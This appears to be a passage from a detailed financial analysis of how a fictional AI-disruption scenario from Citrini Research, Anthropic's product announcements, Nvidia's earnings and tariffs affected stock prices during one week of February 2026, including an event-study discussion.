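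Companies that partner with Anthropic have less to fear than those that compete with it. If Claude needs FactSet's market data to do a banker's work, the bank still has to pay FactSet. *The AI love-hate trade roars* (Choe, 2026) reported that FactSet's shares rose 5.9% on Tuesday and Salesforce's rose 4.1%. It quoted Dan Ives of Wedbush, who had been recommending software shares since early in the month, as saying that Anthropic's tools "will not rip and replace existing software ecosystems" because they are only as useful as the data they can reach.

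The argument is stronger for companies that sell data than for companies that sell seats. A connector keeps the vendor's product in use but doesn't stop customers from buying fewer seats. Even after Tuesday's rise, FactSet was down 30.6% for the year. Some of the buying was probably bargain hunting after Monday's large fall, as *Weekly Wrap* also suggests.

The day's other big announcement helped chipmakers. AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, agreed to supply Meta with AI systems that would use up to 6 gigawatts of electricity, and AMD's shares rose 8.8%. Meta also received the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, depending partly on how many chips it buys. At Tuesday's closing price of $213.84, those shares would be worth about $34 billion, so AMD was in effect offering Meta a large discount. Even so, the deal reassured investors who had worried that spending on AI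 would dry up. The S&P 500 recovered nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss.

### What the software companies reported

The software ETF rose another 3.1% on Wednesday, before the results investors were waiting for. Workday, which sells payroll and human resources software, had beaten profit forecasts but was cautious about the year ahead. Its shares fell at first but closed 2.3% higher. Earlier in the month, a cautious forecast from a software company might well have led to a much worse day for its shares.

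After the market closed, Salesforce reported that quarterly revenue had risen 12% to $11.2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce beats expectations as it doubles down on AI agents* (2026). It earned $3.81 a share before certain costs, against the $3.04 analysts expected. But its revenue forecast for the new financial year was $45.8–46.2 billion, according to iTiger's *Salesforce's stock falls as mixed earnings forecast fails to dispel AI gloom*, and the middle of that range is about 0.2% below the $46.11 billion analysts had expected. The forecast implied growth of 10–11%, but about three percentage points would come from Informatica, a data-management company Salesforce had bought. The rest of the business would grow by only 7–8%.

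However, Salesforce's customers weren't leaving. The company reported $72.4 billion in contracted revenue that it hadn't yet earned, up 14% in a year (Salesforce, 2026). That equals about 21 months of sales at the past year's rate, though investors were more worried about sales beyond that period.

Salesforce shares first slid 4% in evening trading (FXStreet, *Nvidia beats Q4 consensus on top and bottom line*, 2026) but closed 4.0% higher on Thursday. The company had raised its dividend and promised to buy back up to $50 billion of its shares, which the Associated Press (2026) noted would typically boost a share price, so the rise doesn't prove that investors had stopped worrying about growth. On Friday the shares fell 2.3%.

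### Thursday: one company pulls down the index

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, reported its results on the same evening as Salesforce. On Thursday its shares fell 5.5%, their worst day since April 2025, and the S&P 500 fell 0.5%. CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026) attributes more than four-fifths of the index's loss to Nvidia. Seven shares in the index rose for every three that fell.

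Nvidia could account for four-fifths of the S&P 500's 0.54% fall because the index weights companies by their stock-market value. A share's effect on the index is roughly its weight multiplied by its percentage change. Nvidia fell 5.5% and took about 0.43% off the index, which implies a weight of about 8%. All the other companies together accounted for fewer than 8 of the 37 points the index lost. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally rose 0.6% that day. On Wednesday, the usual index had done better, rising 0.8% while the equal-weighted one gained 0.1%.

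Bacon blames Thursday's fall partly on Nvidia's "somewhat tepid outlook". The numbers don't support that description. In its results announcement, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the current quarter, plus or minus 2%, without counting on any sales of data-centre processors to China. Analysts had expected $72.60 billion on average, according to Bajwa (2026), in *Nvidia forecasts upbeat quarterly sales as AI boosts chip demand*. The forecast was 7% above that average, and even the bottom of its range, $76.4 billion, was well above it. The past quarter had gone just as well:

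| Nvidia | Result or forecast | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to 25 January | $68.1 billion | Up 73% in a year |
| Net income, same quarter | $43.0 billion | Up 94% in a year |
| Revenue forecast, next quarter | $78.0 billion | $72.6 billion expected by analysts |

Investors seemed disappointed, as Bacon said, but probably not by the forecast itself. Nvidia's shares rose more than 3% on Wednesday evening, when investors already had the $78 billion figure, then lost that gain overnight and fell throughout Thursday. A disappointing forecast would more likely have pushed the price down at once.

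Nvidia's shares may have fallen partly because investors already expected good results. Its biggest customers, the largest cloud data centre operators such as Amazon and Microsoft, had recently raised their spending plans. Morningstar's *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* suggests that investors might have anticipated strong sales for this reason. If so, the share price already reflected the good news. Investors can also come to expect more than the published forecasts when a company beats them every quarter.

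The bigger doubt was about later years. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, quoted by Morningstar, was surprised that the shares didn't do better but thought the arguments about Nvidia were "longer term in nature". *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday’s spooked stock swoon* (Choe, 2026) connects them to the familiar worry that the big cloud companies might never earn back what they spend on AI. If they cut that spending, Nvidia would lose sales directly. As with software earlier in February, one good quarter couldn't settle such doubts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, tried to answer them that evening. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "confident in their cash flow growing", reasoning that AI companies can't earn revenue without computing power. That is true of the companies selling AI, but it doesn't settle whether their customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

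On Thursday investors doubted that spending on AI would last, which was nearly the opposite of the fear in the Citrini note, where that spending holds up even in a recession. Bacon allows for this difference, describing the week's fears about AI as "both bearish and bullish", but counting all AI selloffs together can easily hide it. Shares in the companies that investors thought AI might replace rose on Thursday. The credit bureau Equifax gained 4.9% after falling 4.6% on Monday, and financial shares as a group rose 1.3%.

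### Friday: job cuts, inflation and a failed lender

After Thursday's close, Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus jobs. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more and better work with AI tools, and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Block announced the cuts despite a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit, to $2.87 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Block's shares rose 16.8% on Friday.

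Block's layoffs looked like the first step of the note's displacement spiral, but one company's cuts don't show that a spiral has begun. AI may also not be the whole reason for them. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024, while its shares lagged, and had already cut jobs several times. A chief executive who wants to cut costs has good reason to present the cuts as a bet on new technology.

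Block's news revived the worry about AI. Software shares fell 1.3%, and private-equity and private-credit companies fell much more. Apollo lost 8.6% and Blue Owl 6%, as the Associated Press' *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026) reported. These companies' exposure to software gave investors an AI-related reason to sell, but they had at least two other reasons.

The collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a UK mortgage firm, raised doubts about how carefully lenders had been checking their loans. *Weekly Wrap* names Apollo among the companies whose shares suffered from it. The collapse could make investors more suspicious of every lender whose loans they can't easily inspect, but it is poor evidence that AI is ruining American software companies.

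The other was inflation. The US producer price index, which measures the prices that businesses receive for their goods and services, rose 0.5% in January, and 0.8% excluding food and energy. Forecasters had expected 0.3% for both. High inflation makes the Federal Reserve less likely to cut interest rates, and high borrowing costs hurt companies that buy businesses with borrowed money and the banks that arrange the deals. Goldman Sachs fell 7.4%. Its share price of more than $850 gives it a large effect on the Dow, which helps explain why the Dow fell 1.1% and the S&P 500 only 0.4%.

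Fear of higher interest rates can't fully explain Friday's trading, because bond yields fell. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose briefly after the inflation report but ended the day at 3.96%, down from 4.02%. Yields fall when investors buy bonds, and many investors seem to have wanted safety more than they feared inflation.

Tension between the United States and Iran gave investors another reason for caution. The two countries were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme while American warships gathered in the region, and Trump told reporters that the talks weren't going well enough. US crude oil rose 2.8% to $67.02 a barrel. Airlines fell the most because they spend heavily on fuel, not because of AI. United lost 8.7% and Delta lost 6.8%.

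On Friday, Nvidia again pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other company. Its shares fell 4.2% after it announced a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Nvidia makes up about 8% of the index, so its fall alone would take about 0.3% off the S&P 500, roughly three-quarters of the day's loss. Many other shares rose, with health-care companies up 1.8% and energy companies up 1.7%.

LPL Financial's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) gives more weight to AI. It attributes Friday's fall to fears of job losses and related worries about private equity and private credit. On this account, Friday's fall was the closer of the two later falls to the note's story. The explanation fits the falls at Apollo and Blue Owl well but fits the airlines badly. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia, which would gain from companies replacing staff with AI, fell so much further than the software ETF.

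### Indian IT shares and other foreign markets

The clearest effect abroad was on India's IT companies, whose clients cancel contracts in the note's scenario. India's main index of IT shares, the Nifty IT, closed 1.4% lower on Monday at 31,550.5, while the broader Nifty 50 rose, according to JKBFSL's *Quick Wrap* (2026). On Tuesday the Nifty IT lost another 1,497 points, or 4.7%, and closed at 30,053.

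*Nifty IT index crash today* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported that all ten companies in the index fell. LTIMindtree lost 6.9%, Tech Mahindra 6.2% and HCL Technologies 5.8%, while Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services each lost 3.6%. The article attributes the fall to both the note and an Anthropic blog post about using Claude Code to modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many large organizations still depend on. Companies often hire Indian contractors for this slow, labour-intensive work, so automating it would threaten a source of the contractors' income.

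The timing suggests that the note alone didn't cause the fall in Indian IT shares. Indian trading ends at 5 a.m. in New York, so Monday's session in Mumbai was over before US markets opened. The Nifty IT fell only modestly that day, although the note had been out since Sunday. The large fall came on Tuesday, after American software shares had lost 4.7% and IBM had had its worst day since 2000. Perhaps few people in Mumbai had read the note by Monday, but they may also have been reacting more to the American selloff than to the note's argument. The index had already lost 17% in the month to Monday. Dalal Street Investment Journal's *Indian Market Falls Over 1%; Nifty IT Hits 30-Month Low* names tariffs alongside AI as a reason for Tuesday's 1.1% fall in the Nifty 50.

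There was little sign of an AI panic outside the United States. On Monday most European indexes fell, but Hong Kong's rose 2.5% as investors there had their first chance to react to the US Supreme Court's tariff ruling. Japan's market was closed for a holiday on Monday, and its main index rose 2.2% on Wednesday.

South Korea's Kospi index rose on each of the first four days of the week and slipped 1% on Friday. Those daily changes compound to a gain of more than 7%. The largest rise, 3.7% on Thursday, was led by technology shares and took the index to a record. The note had described this kind of split between South Korea and India, but investors had been betting on it for some time, and the Kospi was already up nearly 50% for the year.

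## How much of Monday's fall did the note cause?

The note was probably the main reason delivery and credit-card shares fell so far on Monday, but it is a poor explanation for some of the day's biggest losses. IBM and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike both fell further than DoorDash, though Citrini Research had mentioned neither. Investors had several other reasons to sell, and many companies were exposed to more than one of them.

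### What else was in the news

| When | News | Shares with most to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 16 February | Blue Owl restricts withdrawals by its investors | Managers of private-credit funds |
| Friday 20 February | Anthropic announces Claude Code Security | Cybersecurity companies |
| Friday 20 and Saturday 21 February | After the Supreme Court's ruling, President Trump sets a new 10% tariff, then raises it to 15% | Importers |
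| Sunday 22 February | Citrini Research publishes the note | Software, delivery, payments and private credit |
| Monday 23 February | Trump threatens further tariffs | Importers |
| Monday 23 February | Anthropic explains how AI can replace old COBOL programs | IBM and IT-services companies |
| Monday 23 February | Nassim Taleb warns of bankruptcies in software | Software companies |

The tariffs affected the widest range of companies. Trump imposed them under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Investors had hoped that the Supreme Court's ruling would make trade policy more predictable. Sosnick (2026) argued in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers, that the jump in the tariff rate from 10% to 15% within a day had ended that hope. On Monday morning, a few hours after news that the European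 Union had paused approval of its trade deal, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries that reopened their recent deals. SiliconANGLE reported that India had suspended its talks too. Companies that import much of what they sell fell sharply for reasons with no obvious connection to AI, including the furniture retailer Williams-Sonoma (6.0%), Lululemon (4.9%) and Nike (3.6%).

Cybersecurity shares had started falling on Friday, two days before the note came out. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for security flaws in code and suggests repairs for a person to approve. It analyzes how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them, while older scanners mostly search for known patterns. The company reported that its team had already found more than 500 flaws in widely used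 open-source software. CrowdStrike's shares fell 8% that Friday, according to *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now* (Guilfoyle, 2026). JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they build, fell nearly 25%.

CrowdStrike fell another 9.9% on Monday, bringing its two-session loss to about 17%. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, attributes both days' falls to Anthropic's tool. In CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, Peter Dohr argues that investors overreacted, because the tool checks code before a company uses it, whereas CrowdStrike mainly catches intruders in systems that are already running. This is a good point about whether investors were right to sell, but they could have misunderstood the tool and still sold because of it.

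### Why a post about COBOL hurt IBM

The programming language COBOL dates from about 1960, but banks, airlines and governments still depend on it. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) estimates that it handles 95% of ATM transactions in the United States. Most of the people who wrote the COBOL programs still in use have retired, and only a few universities teach the language. An organization that wants to replace a COBOL program must first work out what it does, often by paying consultants for years.

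Anthropic argued that this first step costs the most and that its coding agent, Claude Code, can do much of it. The agent reads the whole program, traces which parts depend on one another, and writes down procedures that nobody remembers. Engineers then decide what to replace first. AI translates one component at a time into a newer language such as Java, and tests compare the new version's output with the old one's. Anthropic expected such projects to take quarters instead of years.

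Many COBOL programs run on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions, and IBM is by far the biggest supplier of these machines. A customer that can't afford to rewrite its COBOL has a strong reason to keep buying them. If rewriting became cheap, some customers could leave. IBM responded that "decades of hardware-software integration cannot be replicated by moving code", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization*. On this view, a bank that translated all its COBOL could still want a mainframe to run the new code.

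Consultants who do this work had an even more direct reason to worry. Accenture fell 6% and Cognizant 6.6%, and SiliconANGLE linked both declines to the COBOL post. But Cognizant also employs many programmers in India, and the note describes clients abandoning Indian IT companies for coding agents, so an investor could have sold Cognizant because of either the post or the note.

### Taleb and Blue Owl

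Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, told investors to expect more volatility and even bankruptcies among software companies. He also thought markets were overestimating how long the current leaders in AI would stay ahead. His warning was broader than the note, in which the companies that build AI keep prospering. Software investors were already nervous that day, and no company's fall shows a distinct effect from his warning.

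Blue Owl's trouble concerned redemptions, which are investors' requests to withdraw money from a fund. A private-credit fund can't quickly sell its loans to meet a rush of requests, so its manager may limit withdrawals. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but it also gives investors in similar funds a reason to worry about their own money. *Weekly Wrap* reported that the Blue Owl news had put asset managers under pressure before Monday's software selling added to it.

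The worry about software loans was older still. *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, shows that private-credit loans to SaaS companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans. The bank also looked at business development companies, which are lending funds that often trade on stock exchanges, and found that those with many software loans had done about 5 percentage points worse since October 2025 than those with few. Investors had therefore been marking down software lenders for months before Citrini Research described their ruin.

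### The market opened flat

The note had been public since Sunday, but the S&P 500 opened roughly unchanged on Monday and briefly rose, which surprised Sosnick. Futures, which let investors bet on the index while the exchange is closed, had fallen overnight and then partly recovered. If most large investors had read and believed the note by 9:30 a.m., the index should have opened much lower.

The same reasoning also counts against the 15% tariff, which investors had known about since Saturday. Only Trump's latest threat, the COBOL post and Taleb's warning were new on Monday. The flat opening is therefore some evidence that Monday's news contributed more to the fall than anything from the weekend did.

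The note could still have contributed to the fall, because a long document by a little-known firm takes time to spread. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) puts the note's length at 7,000 words. Sosnick had never heard of Citrini Research before that day and, in the early afternoon, was still relying on news articles about the note. Guilfoyle says it circulated on Wall Street throughout Monday. *The Citrini report* (FXStreet, 2026) says that in mid-afternoon, London time, people suddenly began citing the note as the reason for a selloff. New York opens at 2:30 p.m. in London, so the explanation took hold soon after trading began. By then the note had gone viral, and traders may have used it to explain a fall that was under way for other reasons.

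### Reporters ranked the causes differently

The Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) puts Trump's tariffs first and fear of AI second, and doesn't mention Citrini Research. Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, by Vlastelica and Ford, begins with the note, then adds the COBOL post and Taleb's warning. SiliconANGLE starts with the COBOL post, followed by tariffs and then the note. Guilfoyle thought tariffs had only prepared the way for a selloff driven by fear of AI, and blamed Anthropic for a large part of it.

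These accounts explain different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Associated Press described the whole market, which included retailers and manufacturers with no particular exposure to AI. Vlastelica and Ford wrote about delivery, payment and software companies, and tariffs don't explain well why those did so much worse than the rest. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that a piece of fiction was one cause of the week's fall.

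*Weekly Wrap* attributes Monday's falls at American Express and Capital One to fears that AI could reduce spending by people with high incomes. It doesn't name the note, but this is one of the note's central arguments. Monday was the first trading day after publication, so investors are unlikely to have started worrying about it independently.

### Did the companies in the note fall furthest?

A former Morgan Stanley analyst told Quartz that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled". The table compares some companies that Citrini Research named with some that it didn't.

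| Company | Named in the note? | Fall on Monday | Other reasons to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR | Yes | 8.9% | Its stakes in software companies; existing worries about private credit |
| Capital One | Yes | 8.8% | Tariffs could weaken consumer spending |
| American Express | Yes | 7.2% | Tariffs could weaken consumer spending |
| DoorDash | Yes | 6.6% | No obvious company news |
| Blackstone | Yes | At least 6% | As for KKR |
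| Visa, Mastercard | Yes | At least 4% | Tariffs could weaken consumer spending |
| Blue Owl | Yes | 3.4% | Its own limits on redemptions |
| IBM | No | 13.1% | The COBOL post |
| MongoDB | No | 11.4% | General selling of software |
| Datadog | No | 11.3% | Claude Code Security; general selling of software |
| CrowdStrike | No | 9.9% | Claude Code Security |
| Expedia | No | 7.4% | General selling of consumer shares |
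| Ares | No | 7.0% | As for KKR |
| Citigroup, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo, Bank of America | No | 3.8–4.5% | Tariffs; worries about lenders |

The note doesn't name any of the four companies with the largest falls in the table. Small wrongly lists Datadog, CrowdStrike and the security company Zscaler among the stocks it names, which makes the note's effect look much larger than it was. Whether the note named a company also matters when interpreting the Dow's 822-point loss, which Small's headline connects with the note. The Dow is weighted by share price, so IBM's fall of $33.78 a share took about a third more off the index than American Express's fall of $24.94.

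Averaging the two halves of the table wouldn't show how much of the fall the note caused, because reporters mostly list the day's biggest losers. A company that Citrini Research didn't name appears here only if its shares fell enough to be reported. Being named is also too narrow a test of whether the note affected a company's shares. Citrini Research describes travel-booking sites as "an early casualty" of AI agents without naming any, so a reader of the note could easily have decided to sell Expedia. A reader could also have sold the large banks, given what the note predicts for white-collar incomes and mortgages.

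Anthropic's announcements explain the falls in IBM and CrowdStrike far better than the note does. The note contains nothing about mainframes or cybersecurity, while Anthropic had just announced something related to each company's business. CrowdStrike's shares had also begun falling before the note was published. MongoDB's fall is harder to explain. Guilfoyle mentions the company together with IBM, but MongoDB sells a much newer kind of database and might even gain customers from companies leaving their old systems. Its fall looks more like part of a general selloff in software shares, which the note could have encouraged.

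It is also hard to explain why the KBW Bank Index lost 4.4%, more than the 3.9% fall in the Dow Jones software index. Guilfoyle suggested that the COBOL post might threaten banks' fees, since cash machines depend on the language, but a cheaper way to replace old programs should save banks money. Tariffs, fear of bad loans and the note's picture of mass unemployment all explain the fall better than the COBOL post does, but any of them could have caused a fall of about that size.

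Blue Owl, which had already limited redemptions, fell least among private-credit managers on Monday. It lost 3.4%, while KKR and Ares lost more than twice as much. If the limits had been the main reason for the selling, Blue Owl would probably have fallen most, although investors had already had several days to react to them. Something newer probably hurt the others. It could have been the note or the fall in software shares, which lowers what private-equity firms can expect to get when they sell their software companies.

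There is direct evidence that people were responding to the note's arguments about card and delivery companies. Asianet Newsable reported that, while American Express was falling, Wells Fargo analysts responded to the day's negative reports about AI by disputing the risks from unemployment and stablecoins. Both risks are prominent in the note, and stablecoins are unrelated to tariffs or COBOL. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang also replied to Citrini Research on X, agreeing that the industry would have to adapt to shopping by AI agents.

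### Measuring an abnormal fall

A statistical method called an event study can do this kind of comparison more carefully. It estimates how much a share moved because of some news by subtracting the movement that one would have expected anyway. The researcher takes a period before the news and measures how the share usually moves with a benchmark, such as a market index. The difference on the day of the news is the abnormal return:

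abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the benchmark moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the share's usual daily return when the benchmark doesn't move. If a share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2, it should fall about 2.4% on a day when the benchmark falls 2%. If the share falls 7% that day instead, its abnormal return is −4.6%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case investors react early or late, and average them across many companies so that chance events at individual companies matter less.

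In *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), Gong, a researcher at University College London, used this method to study how announcements about AI agents affect companies that depend on old software. The study covers 31 US-listed companies. Eight, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, are "legacy-service vendors", which earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that are likely to use such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, whose average return is the benchmark.

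Gong chose Tuesday 24 February as the date of the event, on the view that the market had by then absorbed Anthropic's COBOL news. The main window runs from the trading day before to the trading day after, so it covers Monday to Wednesday. To establish each share's usual behaviour, Gong used roughly 100 trading days ending about a month earlier. The average abnormal returns were as follows:

| Days included | Legacy-service vendors | Financial companies |
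|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 24 and Wednesday 25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| Monday 23 to Wednesday 25 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| Thursday 19 to Friday 27 February | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives Monday's abnormal return, which was about −5.5% for the vendors and −2.9% for the financial companies. Nearly all of the vendors' fall and all of the financial companies' fall therefore came on the day when the COBOL post, the tariff threat and the spreading note were all in the news. The financial companies recovered slightly afterwards.

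Both averages for the three-day window are more than four standard errors below zero. (A standard error measures how much an average could vary by luck.) That would normally make chance an unlikely explanation, but the standard errors understate the uncertainty here because shares in the same industry tend to move together on the same day. Sixteen financial companies therefore provide much less information than sixteen independent tests would.

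### What Gong's figures can't tell us about the note

Gong was studying Anthropic's announcements, so the note isn't one of the events, and the three-day window can't separate the note's effect from that of the tariffs or anything else that happened on Monday. The sixteen financial companies include American Express and Capital One, which the note names. Their falls on Monday alone add one percentage point to the group's average loss before any adjustment for the benchmark.

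The financial companies' losses are hard to explain by COBOL alone. Gong expected companies that sell maintenance to suffer more than those that buy it, and they did. But Gong also reasoned that cheaper modernization could help the buyers by lowering their future costs. The buyers' shares fell anyway, probably because of some other news. That news wasn't necessarily the note. The same sixteen companies did slightly worse around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, than they had in February, with an average abnormal return of −3.06%.

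Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings used terms such as "COBOL", "mainframe" and "core banking". Companies with higher scores tended to fall further, as expected if the COBOL post had driven most of the differences, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Being a legacy-service vendor mattered more. After allowing for the score, these vendors lost a further 2.6 percentage points or so, although that estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero. The score and the type of company together accounted for about a sixth of the variation in abnormal returns.

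The biggest difficulty in measuring the note's effect is the benchmark, which consists of Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. The note features ServiceNow, which loses licences when its customers cut jobs, and Salesforce, which lays off the narrator's friend. If the note knocked 4% off every software share, including these, the method would treat that 4% as the day's normal movement and count only losses beyond it. A vendor with a beta of 1 that fell 4% would have an abnormal return of zero. The seven benchmark companies have an average abnormal return of zero by construction, so Gong's method can't detect a fall that all software companies shared.

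Trading volume suggests there was such a shared reaction. Over the three days, daily trading was roughly 28% above normal in the vendors' shares and about 26% above normal in the benchmark companies' shares. Gong describes this as a broad shock to attention. Something had made investors reconsider large software companies with no special connection to COBOL, but volume alone can't show what it was.

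Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the note's effect. The closest later work, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), measures how strongly each company's shares moved with growth in the use of more than 400 AI models, based on usage records up to April 2026. In the five days around releases of leading AI models, shares of the most exposed companies outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. These figures are averages over many product releases, so they can't show how much a fictional note moved prices on one Monday.

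### A rough estimate from similar companies

A crude version of the missing study is to compare companies in the note with others that faced much of the same news. The large banks, for example, were as exposed as the card companies to general worries about the economy. The four banks in the table above lost 4.1% on average.

| Named in the note | Fall | Comparison | Fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
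| Capital One | 8.8% | Average of four large banks | 4.1% | 4.7 points |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | S&P 500 consumer discretionary sector | 2.2% | 4.4 points |
| American Express | 7.2% | Average of four large banks | 4.1% | 3.1 points |
| Monday.com | About 7% | Software ETF | 4.7% | About 2 points |
| KKR | 8.9% | Ares | 7.0% | 1.9 points |

The differences for Capital One, DoorDash and American Express are the best evidence that the note moved prices. They are large, the note makes specific arguments against all three businesses, and none of the other news explains them well. But they are uncertain by at least a point or two. Card lenders depend more on consumer spending than a large bank does, so tariffs might have hurt them more. If the note also pushed down the banks, the comparison leaves out that part of its effect. By Wednesday's close, Capital One's shares had regained about 85% of Monday's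 loss.

The note plausibly also added to the selling of private-equity firms and smaller software vendors such as Monday.com. But the differences there are smaller, and a two-point gap between two companies is common on a volatile day. Ares fell almost as far as KKR without appearing in the note, so most of KKR's loss probably had to do with its industry. Investors might have sold the whole industry because of the note or because software shares were falling, and it is impossible to tell which from share prices.

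James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini Research, told Bloomberg that he hadn't expected shares to move and called the note a "focus point" for investors who were already worried, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. Rennison, in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, similarly saw the reaction as a sign of "deep skittishness in markets". If they are right, the note and the earlier anxiety together caused part of the fall. The note might have done little in a calm market, and nervous investors might have held their shares for longer without it. Dividing that part of the loss between the two causes would be arbitrary.

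The same problem affects the software ETF's 4.7% fall and the loss on the S&P 500. Financial shares make up roughly an eighth of the S&P 500, so their 3.3% fall accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of the index's 1.0% loss. The note was one reason financial shares fell, alongside tariffs and the trouble in private credit. Chipmakers were also down when Sosnick wrote, but they thrive in the note's scenario, so investors acting only on the note would have had little reason to sell them.

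## Why could an openly fictional scenario move prices?

The Citrini Research note gave investors very little new information, but it could still have lowered what they thought shares were worth by making a disaster seem more likely. Investors might also have sold because so many of them were reading the same story, and hedge funds' existing bets could have made prices move further. All of this could have happened at once, but each explanation implies something different about which shares should have fallen and how long the losses should have lasted.

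### A small change in the odds

Suppose a share is worth $100 if the economy does well and $50 if something like the note's scenario happens. An investor who puts the chance of the scenario at 2% should value the share at:

0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × $50 = $99

If the investor reads the note and raises that chance to 10%, the value becomes:

0.90 × $100 + 0.10 × $50 = $95

The share has lost about 4% of its value, although the investor still thinks there is a 90% chance the disaster won't happen. So a story can lower prices even when every reader knows it is fiction and doesn't expect it to come true.

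The S&P 500's fall on Monday required a smaller change in the odds. In the note, the index ends up roughly 28% below its actual level on 20 February. If investors had first put the chance of that loss at 2%, raising it to about 5.5% would have been enough to lower the index by 1.0%. Tariffs and other news caused part of Monday's fall, so the change in the odds could have been smaller still.

Investors might have changed their estimates without new data because the note showed how trouble in one industry could spread to others. Earlier in February they had mostly considered one industry at a time, while the note traced a path from cancelled software subscriptions to life insurers and mortgages. Van Geelen told Odd Lots that investors are most uncomfortable when they can't see the bear case, the argument for prices to fall. Some readers also had a reason to take him seriously. Fahrutdinov recalls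 in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* that van Geelen announced a bet against Silicon Valley Bank in late 2022, a few months before it collapsed.

If investors had come to think the scenario was more likely, shares in companies that it would hurt but the note didn't name should have fallen too. Some did, including the travel site Expedia and the large banks, although there were other reasons to sell them. The losses should also have lasted until investors had grounds to think the scenario less likely, but most didn't last. The software ETF was back at its earlier level by Wednesday evening. On 19 March, Financial Mail's *Technology is rain* (2026) reported that the ETF had risen more than 10% since that Monday, as people considered the arguments against the note. Perhaps those arguments persuaded investors to lower the odds again, but Anthropic's partnerships with software companies also gave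 them a reason to buy.

Investors were already worried about a crash before Citrini Research described one. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) reported on 5 February that options protecting against a 10% fall in a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 cost more, relative to bets on a rise, than at any time since March 2020. Buyers of those options were insuring against a fall in technology shares, which doesn't mean they expected mass unemployment.

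### Reading the same story at once

No investor can follow thousands of companies closely, so what people happen to notice affects what they trade. The note was easy to notice because it was free, spread on social media over a weekend, and came from a newsletter whose audience Fahrutdinov puts at more than 119,000 subscribers. Joe Weisenthal, co-host of Odd Lots, described people with $100 billion portfolios calling the consultancy Capital Economics because a Substack post had worried them.

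Investors also had few company figures to check the story against. The Irish Times cites a Goldman Sachs finding that 70% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on their earnings calls, but only two had quantified its effect on their earnings. American Express, for example, had given investors no figure for the effect of shopping agents on its business to compare with the note's.

Once some people are selling, others may follow whatever they think of the note. A fund manager who thinks it is nonsense sees DoorDash falling, wonders whether the sellers know something, and sells too. The next person then sees an even larger fall. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people disregard what they know and copy others. *Financial markets as a Le Bonian crowd during boom-and-bust episodes* (2025) draws on work by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, who argue that "little new information"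 can be enough to start a cascade and that the resulting price swings may be brief.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners who took it for news of a Martian invasion. The comparison is slightly unfair to investors, because a trader can know that the note is fiction and still sell, expecting others to sell too.

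Research on attention gives some reason to expect brief price swings. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) summarizes two well-known results. Tetlock found in 2007 that pessimistic news coverage tends to push share prices down before they recover. Da and colleagues found in 2011 that when more people search for a company on Google, its shares tend to rise at first and then fall back. Attention alone might therefore have raised DoorDash's price, but the gloomy story turned that attention into selling.

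A much larger study separates stories from numbers. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, used a language model to sort 4.57 million articles about some 3,000 US stocks into 17 types of news. They calculated each share's abnormal return around the news and subtracted the average for companies of similar size whose coverage was neither good nor bad. Then they checked whether prices kept moving in the direction of the news between 6 and 20 trading days later:

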